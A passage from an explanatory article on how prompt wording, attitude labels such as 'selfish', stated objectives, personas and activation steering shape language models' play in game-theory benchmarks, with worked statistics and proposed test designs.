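|---|---|---|
| Original, with a story about claims and challenges | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Formal, like an academic description | 0.67 | 0.59 |
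| Minimal, with little more than the payoffs | 0.65 | 0.58 |

With the original wording, Claude bluffs seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini and is much closer to the equilibrium rate. With the formal wording, GPT-4o-mini bluffs slightly more often than Claude and is closer to the equilibrium rate. The formal wording raised GPT-4o-mini's rate by 0.595 and Claude's by 0.001, a wording-by-model interaction of 0.594. The standard error of the interaction is about 0.09 if moves are independent. Moves from the same game probably aren't, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

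Claude's behavior may have changed even though its average stayed steady. In the last round, it bluffed in 2 of 9 cases with the original wording, 4 of 10 with the formal one and 7 of 10 with the minimal one. These samples are too small to show whether the wording affected when Claude bluffed.

It is also unclear which part of the wording affected GPT-4o-mini. Only the original version used the word "bluff" and included a worked example of one. A model that has learned to avoid deception might avoid a high claim when the prompt calls it a bluff, but make the same claim when the prompt presents it as one of several legal numbers. The new versions also showed the legal claims in each round as a range that started at the player's own number. The original gave the range as 1 to 6 and explained the lower limit in a sentence, so the option of claiming more may have been less obvious. Pechon-Elkins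 and Chun point out that separating these explanations would require prompts that change one feature at a time.

### Zeros and empty answers

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported the opposite result. In it, the researchers wrote that neither model ever bluffed with the formal or minimal wording, and concluded that rewording the game eliminated bluffing. This result came from an error in the analysis program, which searched for each model's moves in a record of earlier rounds that the logs for the new wordings did not include. When the program found no moves, it reported a bluff rate of 0.0 instead of missing data. Pechon-Elkins and Chun discovered the error when they checked the results against the raw transcripts, and they published the corrected rates.

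They found another error in the main experiment, in which seven models played each other. Each answer, including any hidden reasoning, was limited to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Some models reached the limit before giving an answer, and the program silently filled in a move. In the bluffing game, it did this for 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's, recording each as a claim of 1. A claim of 1 can never be a bluff, so both models looked extremely honest.

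In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the program recorded an empty answer as a defection. Kimi K2 gave empty answers 78% of the time, and since its opponents mostly cooperated, it did very well. The first version of the paper had credited the model with "strategic defection timing". In an auction game, the program filled in the equilibrium bid, which made a model that hadn't answered look like an ideal bidder. The errors also affected models that always answered, because they gained or lost points against opponents whose moves the program had made up. After the researchers removed the invalid moves and the models with too few valid ones, the gap between the best and worst ratings in the bluffing game fell from 626 points to 136.

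These errors can distort any test of wording. If a new description makes a model think for longer, more of its answers may hit the limit, which would change its recorded behaviour even if its decisions stayed the same. The prompt experiment had only one invalid move out of 1,200, so it was nearly free of this problem.

### Five prompts for Kuhn poker

Many readers of a game test want to know which model is best, so it matters whether wording changes the ranking. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MEMO* with Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. A player can bet another chip, and the opponent must match it or give up the round. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, played each other with each of five prompts, which presented the game as a gladiator fight, a technical system, a spiritual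 journey, a relaxed game night and a spy mission.

The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order. If the two rankings agree on $A$ pairs and disagree on $D$, the version that allows for ties is

$$\tau_b = \frac{A-D}{\sqrt{N_1 N_2}},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ count the pairs that the first and the second ranking put in order without a tie. Six models form 15 pairs. If two prompts agree on 12 of them and disagree on 3, without ties, tau is $(12-3)/15 = 0.6$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0 on average.

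Xie and colleagues found that tau varied widely between pairs of prompts and that models often changed places in the rankings. Chance probably accounts for some of this, because players can win three rounds of poker with good cards. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o-mini's win rates in five games varied between runs with the same prompt, with a standard deviation that averaged 45% of the mean. To tell how much the wording contributes to these changes, we would have to compare the tau between different prompts with the tau between repeated tournaments that use the same prompt.

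The five prompts also aren't as equivalent as intended. Only the game-night version says that the two players can never have the same card, although a careful player could work this out from the size of the deck. That version also says that whoever has the most chips wins, while the technical one asks for the largest possible amount. These aims can conflict in the last round, when a player who is ahead and wants to win should avoid some risks that would be worth taking to maximize chips.

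Several prompts contain attitude words. The gladiator prompt asks for "ruthless" brilliance, and the spy prompt describes a bet as taking an "aggressive stance". One model may take "ruthless" as an instruction to bet on weak cards, while another ignores it. Such differences in interpretation can change the ranking, just as they can with attitude labels.

### Forty descriptions of each game

When a study uses only a few prompts, one unusual prompt can have a large influence on the result. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games to test whether a model's behaviour under some descriptions predicts its behaviour under another. They randomly varied the payoffs within each description and recorded the model's choices. They then fitted a simple regression to data from several descriptions, using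 only the payoffs to predict the choice, and applied it to a description left out of that data. For comparison, they fitted a second regression to data from the left-out description.

If the model responds only to payoffs, the two regressions should make nearly the same predictions. The researchers measured the difference with the total variation distance between two distributions, each of which pairs the model's actual choices with one regression's predictions:

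$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_{0\le f\le 1}\big|\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f\big|.$$

Here $f$ can be any way of scoring a prediction and a choice between 0 and 1, and the distance is the largest difference in average score that any such rule could produce. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For four small and medium-sized models, the average was 0.349, but it depended heavily on the game:

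| Game | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.05 |
| Guessing a fraction of the average guess (Beauty Contest) | about 0.20 |
| Games with two players and two actions each | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | 0.46 |
| Offering a split that the other can reject (Ultimatum) | 0.48 |
| Giving away part of a sum (Dictator) | 0.53 |
| Sending money that the other may return (Trust) | 0.53 |

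The distance measure records whether two regressions' predictions differ, not by how much. Two regressions that predict contributions of 4 and 6 can be as far apart as two that predict 0 and 10. Nor does a distance of 0.35 mean that the models changed 35% of their choices. The effect of rewording appears smaller on another of the paper's measures. On average, the description the models saw explained an additional 7.6% of the variation in their choices when they answered without reasoning, and 3.4% when they reasoned first.

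The wording had the largest effects in games about sharing and trust. In the Dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give away, and the other has no say. A player who wants only money should give nothing, so any generosity depends on what else the player cares about. The payoffs don't determine that, so the story can influence it. A lottery choice also depends on taste, because people differ in how much risk they accept, but it involves no other player to treat fairly.

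Asking the models to reason first lowered the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. The distance fell by 80% in the two-player games with explicit payoffs but rose by 21% in the Ultimatum game. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can direct a model's attention to the payoffs or give it more opportunity to develop ideas about fairness that the story suggested. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason, had a distance of 0.05 in the two-player games and 0.13 in the Beauty Contest, close to the best of the other models in both.

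### Higher stakes and other languages

Researchers can also go beyond rewording and still leave the strategic problem the same, either by multiplying all payoffs by the same number, which doesn't affect which action is best, or by translating the prompt. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) did both with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 games in five languages, trying to keep their prison terms short. The terms were a tenth of the usual length, unchanged or ten times as long.

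The researchers trained a classifier to recognise four standard strategies from a player's moves. The share of GPT-4o players that always defected fell from about 49% with the shortest prison sentences to 21% with the longest. Claude's cooperation rate rose by about 25 percentage points, while Mistral's hardly changed. A comparison of the models therefore depends on whether the prison terms in the prompt are months or decades long.

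The share of players who always defected also varied by language. Averaged over all stakes, it was 30% in Arabic and 22% in English, a difference of 8 points, compared with 12 points between GPT-4o and Claude. At the highest stakes, the strategies in English and French were almost the same.

We can't tell from the experiment whether these effects come from the stakes and language alone. Defecting was always "Option A", so a model that tends to pick the first option under some conditions would seem less cooperative under those conditions. The prompt also gave each player a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality, and translating the prompt meant translating those words. If a model takes the Arabic word for "selfish" more literally than the English one, this difference in how it interprets an attitude label will look like a language effect in the results.

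### When wording hardly mattered

Recent models that reason before they answer can be very stable. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models in a game in which one player, Row, wants to match the other player, Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. Row's prize comes first in each cell:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | $ku,\ u$ | $u,\ 2u$ |
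| **Row plays Bottom** | $u,\ 2u$ | $2u,\ u$ |

The number $k$ was 2, 4 or 8. Each model saw 12 versions of the prompt, which differed only in the order of the actions and the letters that stood for them. If Row assumes that Column is equally likely to play Left or Right, Row expects to earn $(k+1)u/2$ from Top and $1.5u$ from Bottom. The two are equally good when $k=2$, but Top is better by $u$ when $k=4$ and by $3u$ when $k=8$.

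The results for Gemma 4, one of Google's models with downloadable weights, show how much this matters. The table gives the share of answers in which it played Top as Row with a base prize of 100 dollars:

| | Top listed first | Top listed second |
|---|---|---|
| $k=2$, immediate answer | 100% | 0% |
| $k=4$, immediate answer | 100% | 0% |
| $k=8$, immediate answer | 100% | 85% |
| $k=2$, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
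| $k=4$, with reasoning | 99.6% | 100% |
| $k=8$, with reasoning | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Without reasoning, the order of the actions determined the choice even when $k$ was 4, but with reasoning it did so only when the actions were equally good. The same was largely true of the other models. When they reasoned and $k$ was 4 or 8, Foster's tests showed no difference between the 12 prompts in either role for five of the six models. The exception, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, chose the first listed action in 95.5% of its answers as Column.

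Three of the five stable models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave only ten answers per prompt, so the tests could easily have missed moderate effects in them. Gemini may have had such an effect. When $k$ was 4, it played Top as Row 73% of the time if Top came first and 50% if it came second. With 60 answers in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred tries, but we picked it out after seeing the data.

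Even when play was stable, it wasn't equilibrium play. In equilibrium, Row should choose Top half the time whatever $k$ is, because a predictable Row player is easy to exploit. But when $k$ was 8, the models that reasoned chose Top at least 95% of the time. When $k$ was 2, they chose Top about 50% of the time, which matched the equilibrium only because Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts. With a single prompt, the same models would have chosen Top almost always or almost never.

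These prompts also had no stories, friends or loaded words. They tested whether models ignore letters and order, which is easier than ignoring a suggestion that the other player is an old friend.

### Small pushes and changes of aim

A simple formula can explain why the same models are sensitive in one game and stable in another. Suppose that a model cooperates with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\lambda\,\Delta u+b)}},$$

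where $\Delta u$ is how much more cooperating earns, $\lambda$ is how strongly the model responds to payoffs, and $b$ is a push from the wording. If the payoffs don't favour either action, changing $b$ from −1 to 1 raises cooperation from 27% to 73%. If $\lambda\,\Delta u$ is 4, the same change only raises it from 95% to 99%. Wording should therefore matter most when the choice is close or the model gives little thought to the payoffs, which fits Foster's results with and without reasoning. It also costs the player little when the actions are about equally good, unless an opponent can exploit the pattern.

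A push of this kind is a poor explanation for GPT-4's behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Going from 1% to 99% cooperation would require $b$ to rise by more than 9, even though defecting earns more whatever the other player does. The friends story more likely changed GPT-4's objective. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who values each of the other player's points at more than two thirds of one of their own should always cooperate. The story could have led GPT-4 to value the friend's points that highly, and the word "collective" might have the same effect.

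Whether this is a mistake depends on what the payoffs mean. If they already include everything the player cares about, the friendship shouldn't change the player's choice. If they are just money or points, many people would treat a friend differently from a business rival, and a user might want an assistant to do the same. A prompt that leaves the player's aim open doesn't specify which case applies.

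An attitude label is supposed to change the model's aim, so a model that plays exactly as before when researchers replace "selfish" with "collective" has usually ignored the instruction. A rewording that preserves the payoffs should leave play unchanged, and we can count any change as an error, at least if one action is clearly better. To judge the response to a label, we would first have to know how large the change should be, which depends on what the word means. A model could therefore pass all of Foster's tests and still interpret "selfish" in an unusual way. The prompt check by Willis, Zhao and colleagues had the same limitation.

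## Stating the objective instead of naming an attitude

Researchers need not decide what "selfish" means if they tell the model what to maximise. This would have been a small change in the 2026 experiments, because Willis, Zhao and colleagues already explain to readers that the two attitudes put either the agent's own welfare or the group's welfare first. The models were given only the labels. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma study, Willis, Du and colleagues used "attitude" for a behaviour the model should show. A stated objective can replace a label that stands for an aim, but if "aggressive" stands for a way of playing, such as defecting first, the researcher has to describe the play instead.

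Researchers have also tried leaving out the attitude label, telling the model how much weight to give its own and other players' payoffs, describing a character, and changing the model's internal activations.

### One prompt with a line that changes

To compare these options fairly, everything else in the prompt should stay the same. Here is a prompt for the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2:

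> You are one of four players in a game that lasts 20 rounds. In each round, every player receives one unit and chooses A or B without knowing what the others will choose. Choosing A puts the unit into a common pot, and choosing B keeps it. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four players. After each round, you learn how many of the other players chose A. The other players follow strategies that other AI systems wrote.
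>
> [attitude line]
>
> Write a complete strategy for this game. State exactly when to choose A and when to choose B, including in the first and last rounds.

Only the attitude line differs between versions:

| Version | Attitude line |
|---|---|
| No attitude | (left out) |
| Bare label | The strategy should be selfish. |
| Own total | The strategy should earn you as many units as possible over all 20 rounds, whatever the other players earn. |
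| Group's total | The strategy should make the combined units of all four players, including you, as high as possible over all 20 rounds. |
| Lead | The strategy should put you as far as possible ahead of the other players' average over all 20 rounds, however many units you earn. |
| Weights | The strategy should maximise your own units plus 0.5 times the other players' combined units over all 20 rounds. |
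| Character | You are a shrewd businessperson with an eye for personal profit. |
| Label with definition | The strategy should be selfish, meaning that it should earn you as many units as possible over all 20 rounds, whatever the other players earn. |

A second set could pair the word "collective" with the group's total. The prompt labels the actions A and B because a word like "cooperate" is itself suggestive. Half of the prompts should swap the two letters. The prompt also avoids the words "score" and "win", which would hint at an aim even in the version without an attitude.

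### No attitude at all

Leaving out the attitude line shows a model's disposition. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models on 38 games this way. Each trial labeled the two options with a random pair of letters, such as J and F or Q and X, and randomized their order, so a tendency to pick the first option or a particular letter wouldn't make a model look more cooperative.

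The models played similarly in competitive and coordination games. They coordinated successfully between 62% and 85% of the time and scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models.

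Some of the gap between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 could be because they faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly smaller models, including GPT-5 Nano, played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine largest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, and only once in each pairing. But this can't explain most of the gap, because Gemini 3 Flash was in the same group as GPT-5 Nano and cooperated 56.8% of the time.

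The paper suggests that models learn competitive skill from the text they all train on, and cooperativeness from each developer's later training. The models may also have agreed more in competitive games because the aim is clearer in those games. A bidder in an auction presumably wants the item at a good price, but a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma could want points for itself or for both players, and the prompt doesn't specify which.

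This makes it hard to judge how well a model played. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last of ten rounds, although it had cooperated more than half the time until then. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round, which was an elementary mistake if the aim was to earn points, but may not have been a mistake if Claude gave some weight to the other player's points.

When a prompt names no attitude, models may also supply an aim themselves. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a public goods game for two players with 100 dollars each and a multiplier of 1.3. The model wrote that it was trying to maximise its potential gain, then contributed 50 dollars. If the players share the pot equally, each dollar contributed returns only 65 cents, so the contribution cost the model 17.50 dollars in that round. The model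 could have been trying to encourage the other player over the game's five rounds, or it could have misjudged the incentives.

### An explicit aim

Researchers have stated objectives in game tests of language models almost from the start. Phelps and Russell describe an early study by John Horton in which GPT-3 had to divide money between itself and another player. Horton told the model that it cared only about its own payoff, only about the total payoff, or only about fairness. These instructions had the expected effects on the newer versions of GPT-3 but no effect on the older ones.

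An explicit aim has the advantage that we can work out what it implies. In the matched prompt, every player gets half a unit for each unit that anyone contributes. The next table shows how much a contribution is worth under each aim, and how much it is worth to get somebody else to contribute:

| Aim | Contributing one unit | Getting another player to contribute one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Own total | −0.5 | +0.5 |
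| Lead over the others' average | −1 | +0.33 |
| Group's total | +1 | +1 |
| Own units plus 0.5 times the others' | +0.25 | +0.75 |

A player who wants units for itself breaks even if its contribution results in one more contribution from someone else, while a player who wants a lead needs three more to break even. Both should keep their unit in the last round, but the first player has much better reasons to contribute early.

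A player who wants the highest group total should contribute in the last round. In earlier rounds, withholding could still make sense if it makes the others contribute more later. So the aim doesn't determine the strategy, and the model still has to predict how its opponents will react.

An objective can be ambiguous in other ways. "As many units as possible" could refer to the average result or to the result against the worst opponents. In groups of more than two players, a lead could be over the average of the others or over the best of them. Researchers can resolve these ambiguities in the prompt, but this makes the prompt longer and less like something a user would write.

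### Weights on other players' payoffs

A weight on other people's units can state exactly any of the many aims between caring only about oneself and caring equally about everyone. In the matched prompt, a weight of 0.5 makes each contribution worthwhile because it is above the threshold of one third for a group of four.

In the most common test of social value orientation, the psychologists' name for such weights, a person makes six choices, each from nine ways of allocating points to themselves and someone else. One question offers allocations between 100 points for oneself with 50 for the other person, and 50 for oneself with 100 for the other. The score is an angle calculated from the average number of points the person gave to each:

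$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{c}_{\text{other}} - 50}{\bar{c}_{\text{self}} - 50}\right)$$

The test classifies people above 57.15° as altruists, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as cooperative, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualists, and those below −12.04° as competitive. We can calculate which angles the simplest aims produce, assuming that a player picks the middle option whenever all nine are equally good:

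| What the player maximises | Average for self | Average for other | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other's points | 70.0 | 86.7 | 61° |
| The total | 80.0 | 80.0 | 45° |
| Its own points | 92.5 | 50.0 | 0° |
| Its lead | 90.0 | 38.3 | −16° |

The three objectives in the matched prompts therefore fall into three different categories. But the angle measures weights only coarsely. A player who values each of the other person's points at 0.2 of one of its own gets an angle of 8°. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 both produce 37°.

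*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) used this test to make models play more like people in the Centipede Game. Two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or pass. Whoever ends it takes three quarters of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with each pass, so the first player can take 30 and leave 10, or pass and let the second player take 60 and leave 20. If both players pass until the end, they get nothing in one version and half the pot each in the other.

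Players who care only about their own money should end the game immediately if they expect the other player to reason the same way. In both versions, taking earns more than passing at the last step, so the player who moves just before should also take, and so on back to the first step. This can change if players also give weight to the other's money. At the last step of the version with a fair ending, the player can take 180 and leave 60, or pass so that both get 140. Passing is better for anyone who values the other player's money more than half as much as their own.

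More than 300 people had already taken the test and played one of the two versions. Saponara and colleagues gave their test answers to eight models, one person at a time. Each prompt contained the person's six choices, the resulting angle, a verbal label for it, and an instruction to act on these preferences. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers read the probability of each move directly from the models' output.

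The higher the angle in the prompt, the less likely the models were to end the game. The only exception was the last step of the version where passing leaves both players with nothing, where even a player who cares about the other should take the money. With these profiles, the models also behaved more like the human players, and the average error fell by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and by 36% in the version with a fair ending. In the version that ends with nothing, a program that chose at random was still closer to the human players than six of the eight models were.

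These results show that models can turn information about preferences into at least roughly suitable moves. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the numbers, because the prompt also included an attitude label. Playing like people is also different from playing well. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to the human players in the version with a fair ending, but passed the game's comprehension test less than 23% of the time.

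The researchers also gave the test without a profile, to measure the models' own orientation. Reversing the order of the nine options changed the angles. GPT-5.4 switched from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. A researcher who wants a model to use a particular weight should therefore state that weight in the prompt rather than rely on the model's answers to such a test.

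A prompt can also express weights in ordinary language. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) set numerical targets for how much a player should care about money, inequality and the environment, and how much of its concern for money should be for the other player. They then described these priorities in words, much as a user might. Three models played a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game with each of 24 such profiles, and in a control condition with no profile, against a partner whose rule the prompt explained.

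The priorities that the researchers inferred from the models' play broadly matched the instructions, though the match varied with the priority, the model and the game. So even a fairly careful description of an aim doesn't guarantee that every model gives it the same weight. Stating the weight as a number would remove one source of doubt. But few users think in such numbers, and in a one-round public goods game the number would reduce the test to arithmetic.

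### A described character

A character gives the model more to go on than a single word, but often combines several aims. Phelps and Russell gave three versions of GPT-3.5 twelve characters in four groups, and three control prompts. They also had the models play a Dictator Game, where the model alone decides how much money to give away. These were the average rates of cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the average shares given away in the Dictator Game:

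| Group | Prisoner's Dilemma | Dictator Game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The order is sensible, but the selfish and competitive groups are hard to interpret. The competitive characters included an athlete who wants to win at any cost and an equities trader who puts personal gain first. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the trader has a reason to cooperate that the athlete lacks.

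Phelps and Russell conjectured that the selfish characters would sometimes cooperate in order to exploit the other player's trust later, but the hypothesis they tested predicted minimal cooperation whatever the partner did. A model that behaved as they conjectured would therefore have failed their test. The same characters also led to different kinds of play within one family of models. The two older versions of GPT-3.5 cooperated less with partners who defected, while the partner's behavior made no significant difference to the newest.

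The Dictator Game prompt also gave every character, even the selfless philanthropist, the objective of earning money for itself. Phelps and Russell kept this line so that only the character would differ between groups, which is good experimental practice. But the altruistic result therefore depends partly on how the models resolved the contradiction between the character and the objective. The control prompts also stated an objective without naming an attitude, though one of them, "You are a helpful assistant", could suggest one.

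*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 characters with four small open models. Split or Steal was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, played in Portuguese over 15 rounds, and the two players talked before each choice. The characters had names, ages and short life stories. One was a car salesman who always thinks of his own gain, and another was a teacher who keeps her word. Their partner was always GPT-4.1 mini, which was given no character.

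Both players chose to split in about 74% of the rounds. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, split in every round of most sessions, so the characters can't have made much difference to them. The two Gemma models varied their play more. Comparing how "selfish" the four models are would therefore mostly show in which models a character overrode the cooperative disposition.

The researchers sorted the characters into five groups by personality, using Claude Opus 4.6 to rate each one. The "Principled" group was among the most cooperative, although it included a woman who trains to win and always wants to be ahead. Characters in the "Analytical" group exploited their partners most, but there were only two of them, one emotionally detached and one fond of risk. Neither description mentions exploiting anybody. Each combination of character, model and temperature setting had only one session,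 so the results can't show which detail of a life story mattered.

A character description is a reasonable way to simulate a particular kind of person. When used to measure strategic capability, it has the same problem as the bare label, with more words that models can interpret differently.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Researchers can also leave the prompt alone and change what happens inside the model. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, did this with three small models in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The method, called activation steering, uses a second network that breaks a model's internal state down into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. To steer the model, the researcher adds a feature's direction $d$ to the internal state $x$ at one layer while the model processes the prompt:

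$$x' = x + \omega d$$

A positive strength $\omega$ adds the feature and a negative one subtracts it. Every prompt contained the results of three rounds and an instruction to earn as much money as possible. Chojnacki recorded how likely the model was to defect in the fourth round for each of the 64 possible histories.

In Gemma 2B, the average probability of defection was 22% after adding a feature associated with "sacrifice" and 69% after subtracting it. A feature for "trust" hardly made a difference, with probabilities of 47% and 50%. In Llama 3 8B, a feature for good and bad faith changed the defection rate by 28 percentage points. The direction of this effect is unclear because the lower rate came from adding the feature according to the paper's text, but from subtracting it according to the table.

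Steering removes the attitude label from the prompt, but someone still has to decide what each feature means. Chojnacki interpreted each feature from the texts that activate it most. The "sacrifice" feature also responds to other concepts. A feature for the environment had a large effect in two of the models, though the game has nothing to do with the environment. The largest effect in Gemma 2B came from features for "green" and "blue", the names of the two options. Adding "green" probably just made the model more likely to write that word. A change in cooperation therefore doesn't show that steering changed the model's aim.

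Comparing models with steering is harder still, because the researcher has to find matching features in each model and choose a strength for each, with no obvious way to make the strengths equivalent. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models. It is more useful for studying how a model represents an attitude than for ranking models by skill.

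### Objections to stating the objective

A stated objective rules out some interpretations that an attitude label allows. "Selfish" could mean wanting many units or wanting more than the other players, while "as many units as possible, whatever the other players earn" could hardly mean the second. We can also calculate how well a strategy meets a stated objective against known opponents, which we can't do for "selfish" without first choosing a meaning. Models could still interpret a stated objective in different ways, and the results of Abels and colleagues suggest that they do. If two phrasings of the same objective lead to different play, at least one of them has caused an error.

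The objective may also give away the strategy. A prompt that tells the model to build up trust and then defect in the last round tests whether the model can follow instructions. An objective should therefore describe the outcome and leave out the moves. Even then, the phrase "whatever the other players earn" could make a model think of defecting. Without the phrase, though, a model with a cooperative disposition might take the others' earnings into account. A researcher could test both versions.

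Some models may soften an aim that sounds harmful, or refuse it, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the academic scenario. An objective stated in units sounds less harmful than "exploitative", so it may reduce refusals. The lead version could increase them, because it asks the model to disregard its own gains to beat others. Researchers should count refusals separately for each version and never record them as cooperation or defection.

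Phelps and Russell planned 6,480 Prisoner's Dilemma games for each group, but left out games in which the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer. This removed 4% of the games in the cooperative group, 10% in the selfish group, 14% in the competitive group and 15% in the control group. The control group lost the largest share, so harsh characters can't be the only reason games were excluded.

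A softened strategy is harder to detect than a refusal. A model might accept the aim of earning as many units as possible and still write a strategy that contributes in the last round. The model could be reluctant to exploit others, or it could have failed to notice that the round is the last. Stating the objective lets researchers see that the strategy falls short, but not why.

The most serious objection is that results from a precise objective don't show what users who give vague instructions would get. Willis, Zhao and colleagues wanted to study vague instructions, so replacing "selfish" with a precise objective would have changed what they were studying. A developer could even draw a false conclusion from the results, because a model that plays very well when told to maximise its units may still play poorly for users who type something shorter.

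### Running both versions

The objection is a good reason to keep the bare label, but not to use it alone. Researchers can run the label and the stated objective side by side, with the same models, the same opponents and the same rest of the prompt. Suppose two models write strategies for the public goods game, and the average number of units they earn is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | "Selfish" | "As many units as possible" | Gain from stating the objective |
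|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 47 | 7 |
| Model B | 45 | 46 | 1 |

A user who wants units and types "selfish" should choose Model B, which earns 5 more than Model A. But when the prompt states the aim, Model A earns 1 more than Model B, so it isn't worse at strategy. Stating the aim therefore helps Model A by 6 units more than it helps Model B, and this difference is the wording-by-model interaction. Researchers who tested only the label would have mistaken Model B's advantage for a difference in strategic capability. They would have missed that users who type "selfish" get less from Model A if they had tested only the stated objective.

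The comparison also helps address the safety concern. If Model A looks harmless when asked to be selfish, the second column shows how harmless it remains when a user asks for units directly.

Researchers can keep the opponents the same by using fixed programs or a fixed set of strategies from several models.

Stating the objective could improve results for reasons other than better interpretation. A longer instruction could make a model reason more carefully, or the word "selfish" could lead it to write a caricature even if it correctly interprets the label as a request for units. The version that gives both the label and its definition helps distinguish these explanations. If Model A also earned 47 units with that version, the definition would be enough to correct its play. If it still earned only 40, the word would be affecting its strategy even with the meaning spelled out.

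## Separating what a model understood from how well it plays

Comparing how each model plays under a label and under a stated objective shows how much worse it plays with the undefined word, but not what it took the word to mean. We can ask the model for its aim and score its strategy against that aim, or have one model interpret the label and another write the strategy. We can also have every model rate the same strategies for selfishness, or replace the label with a meaningless word to see how much any adjective changes play. Researchers have run parts of the first of these four tests on language models. The other three are best treated as proposals for attitude labels, though researchers have tried tests similar to each.

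### Scoring a strategy against the model's own aim

Before the model writes a strategy, we give it the rules and the label and ask what quantity the strategy should make as large as possible. The model then writes the strategy, which plays against a fixed set of opponents, and we calculate how far it fell short of the best possible result. Game theorists call this shortfall regret:

$$R_v(\sigma) = \max_{\sigma'} V_v(\sigma') - V_v(\sigma)$$

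Here $\sigma$ is the model's strategy, $\sigma'$ is any strategy it could have written, and $V_v$ is how much of the aim $v$ a strategy achieves against these opponents. A regret of 0 means no strategy could have done better.

When one of the typical Selfish programs of Willis, Zhao and colleagues plays with three players who always contribute, a player in its position could earn at most 50 units for itself, by never contributing, or at most 160 for the group, by always contributing.

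| Program | Regret if the aim is its own total | Regret if the aim is the group's total |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's | 4.25 | 11.5 |
| GPT's | 8.5 | 3 |
| Gemini's | 8.8 | 2.3 |

Claude's program is the best of the three for one aim and the worst for the other. If two models state different aims, we should also divide each model's regret by the gap between the best and worst possible results for its aim, because that gap differs between the two aims.

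The fair benchmark for a player's score is the best result that a single strategy can achieve against the whole set of opponents, because the highest scores against each opponent may not be achievable together. Suppose one opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds always cooperates, and another cooperates until the player defects, then defects forever. A player can earn 5,000 points from the first or 3,002 from the second, but no single strategy can earn both scores, because the two opponents behave identically until the player defects.

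Huynh and colleagues calculated exact best responses in their ten-round collective-risk game, where each player can contribute up to 40 units towards the shared target. They put one model in a group with five scripted players and checked all 59,049 possible sequences of the model's contributions. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best response was to contribute an equal share, which most of the models tended to do anyway.

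The prompt in these games never stated an aim, so the researchers had to assume that the models wanted money for themselves. In some of the games, though, the assumption hardly matters. If the five partners contribute 4 units in every round, they reach the target without help. Any contribution from the model then lowers its own total, the group's total and its lead over the others. These are the average amounts the models contributed anyway:

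| Model | Before the target was reached | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.7 | 16.2 |

A model couldn't know in advance that its partners would keep contributing, so the first column includes some reasonable caution. The second column is entirely waste under all three aims. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some models may have lost count, but that would be a failure of skill, not an unusual reading of the prompt. Situations where every plausible aim calls for the same move are useful because they test skill even if no one knows how the model interpreted the prompt.

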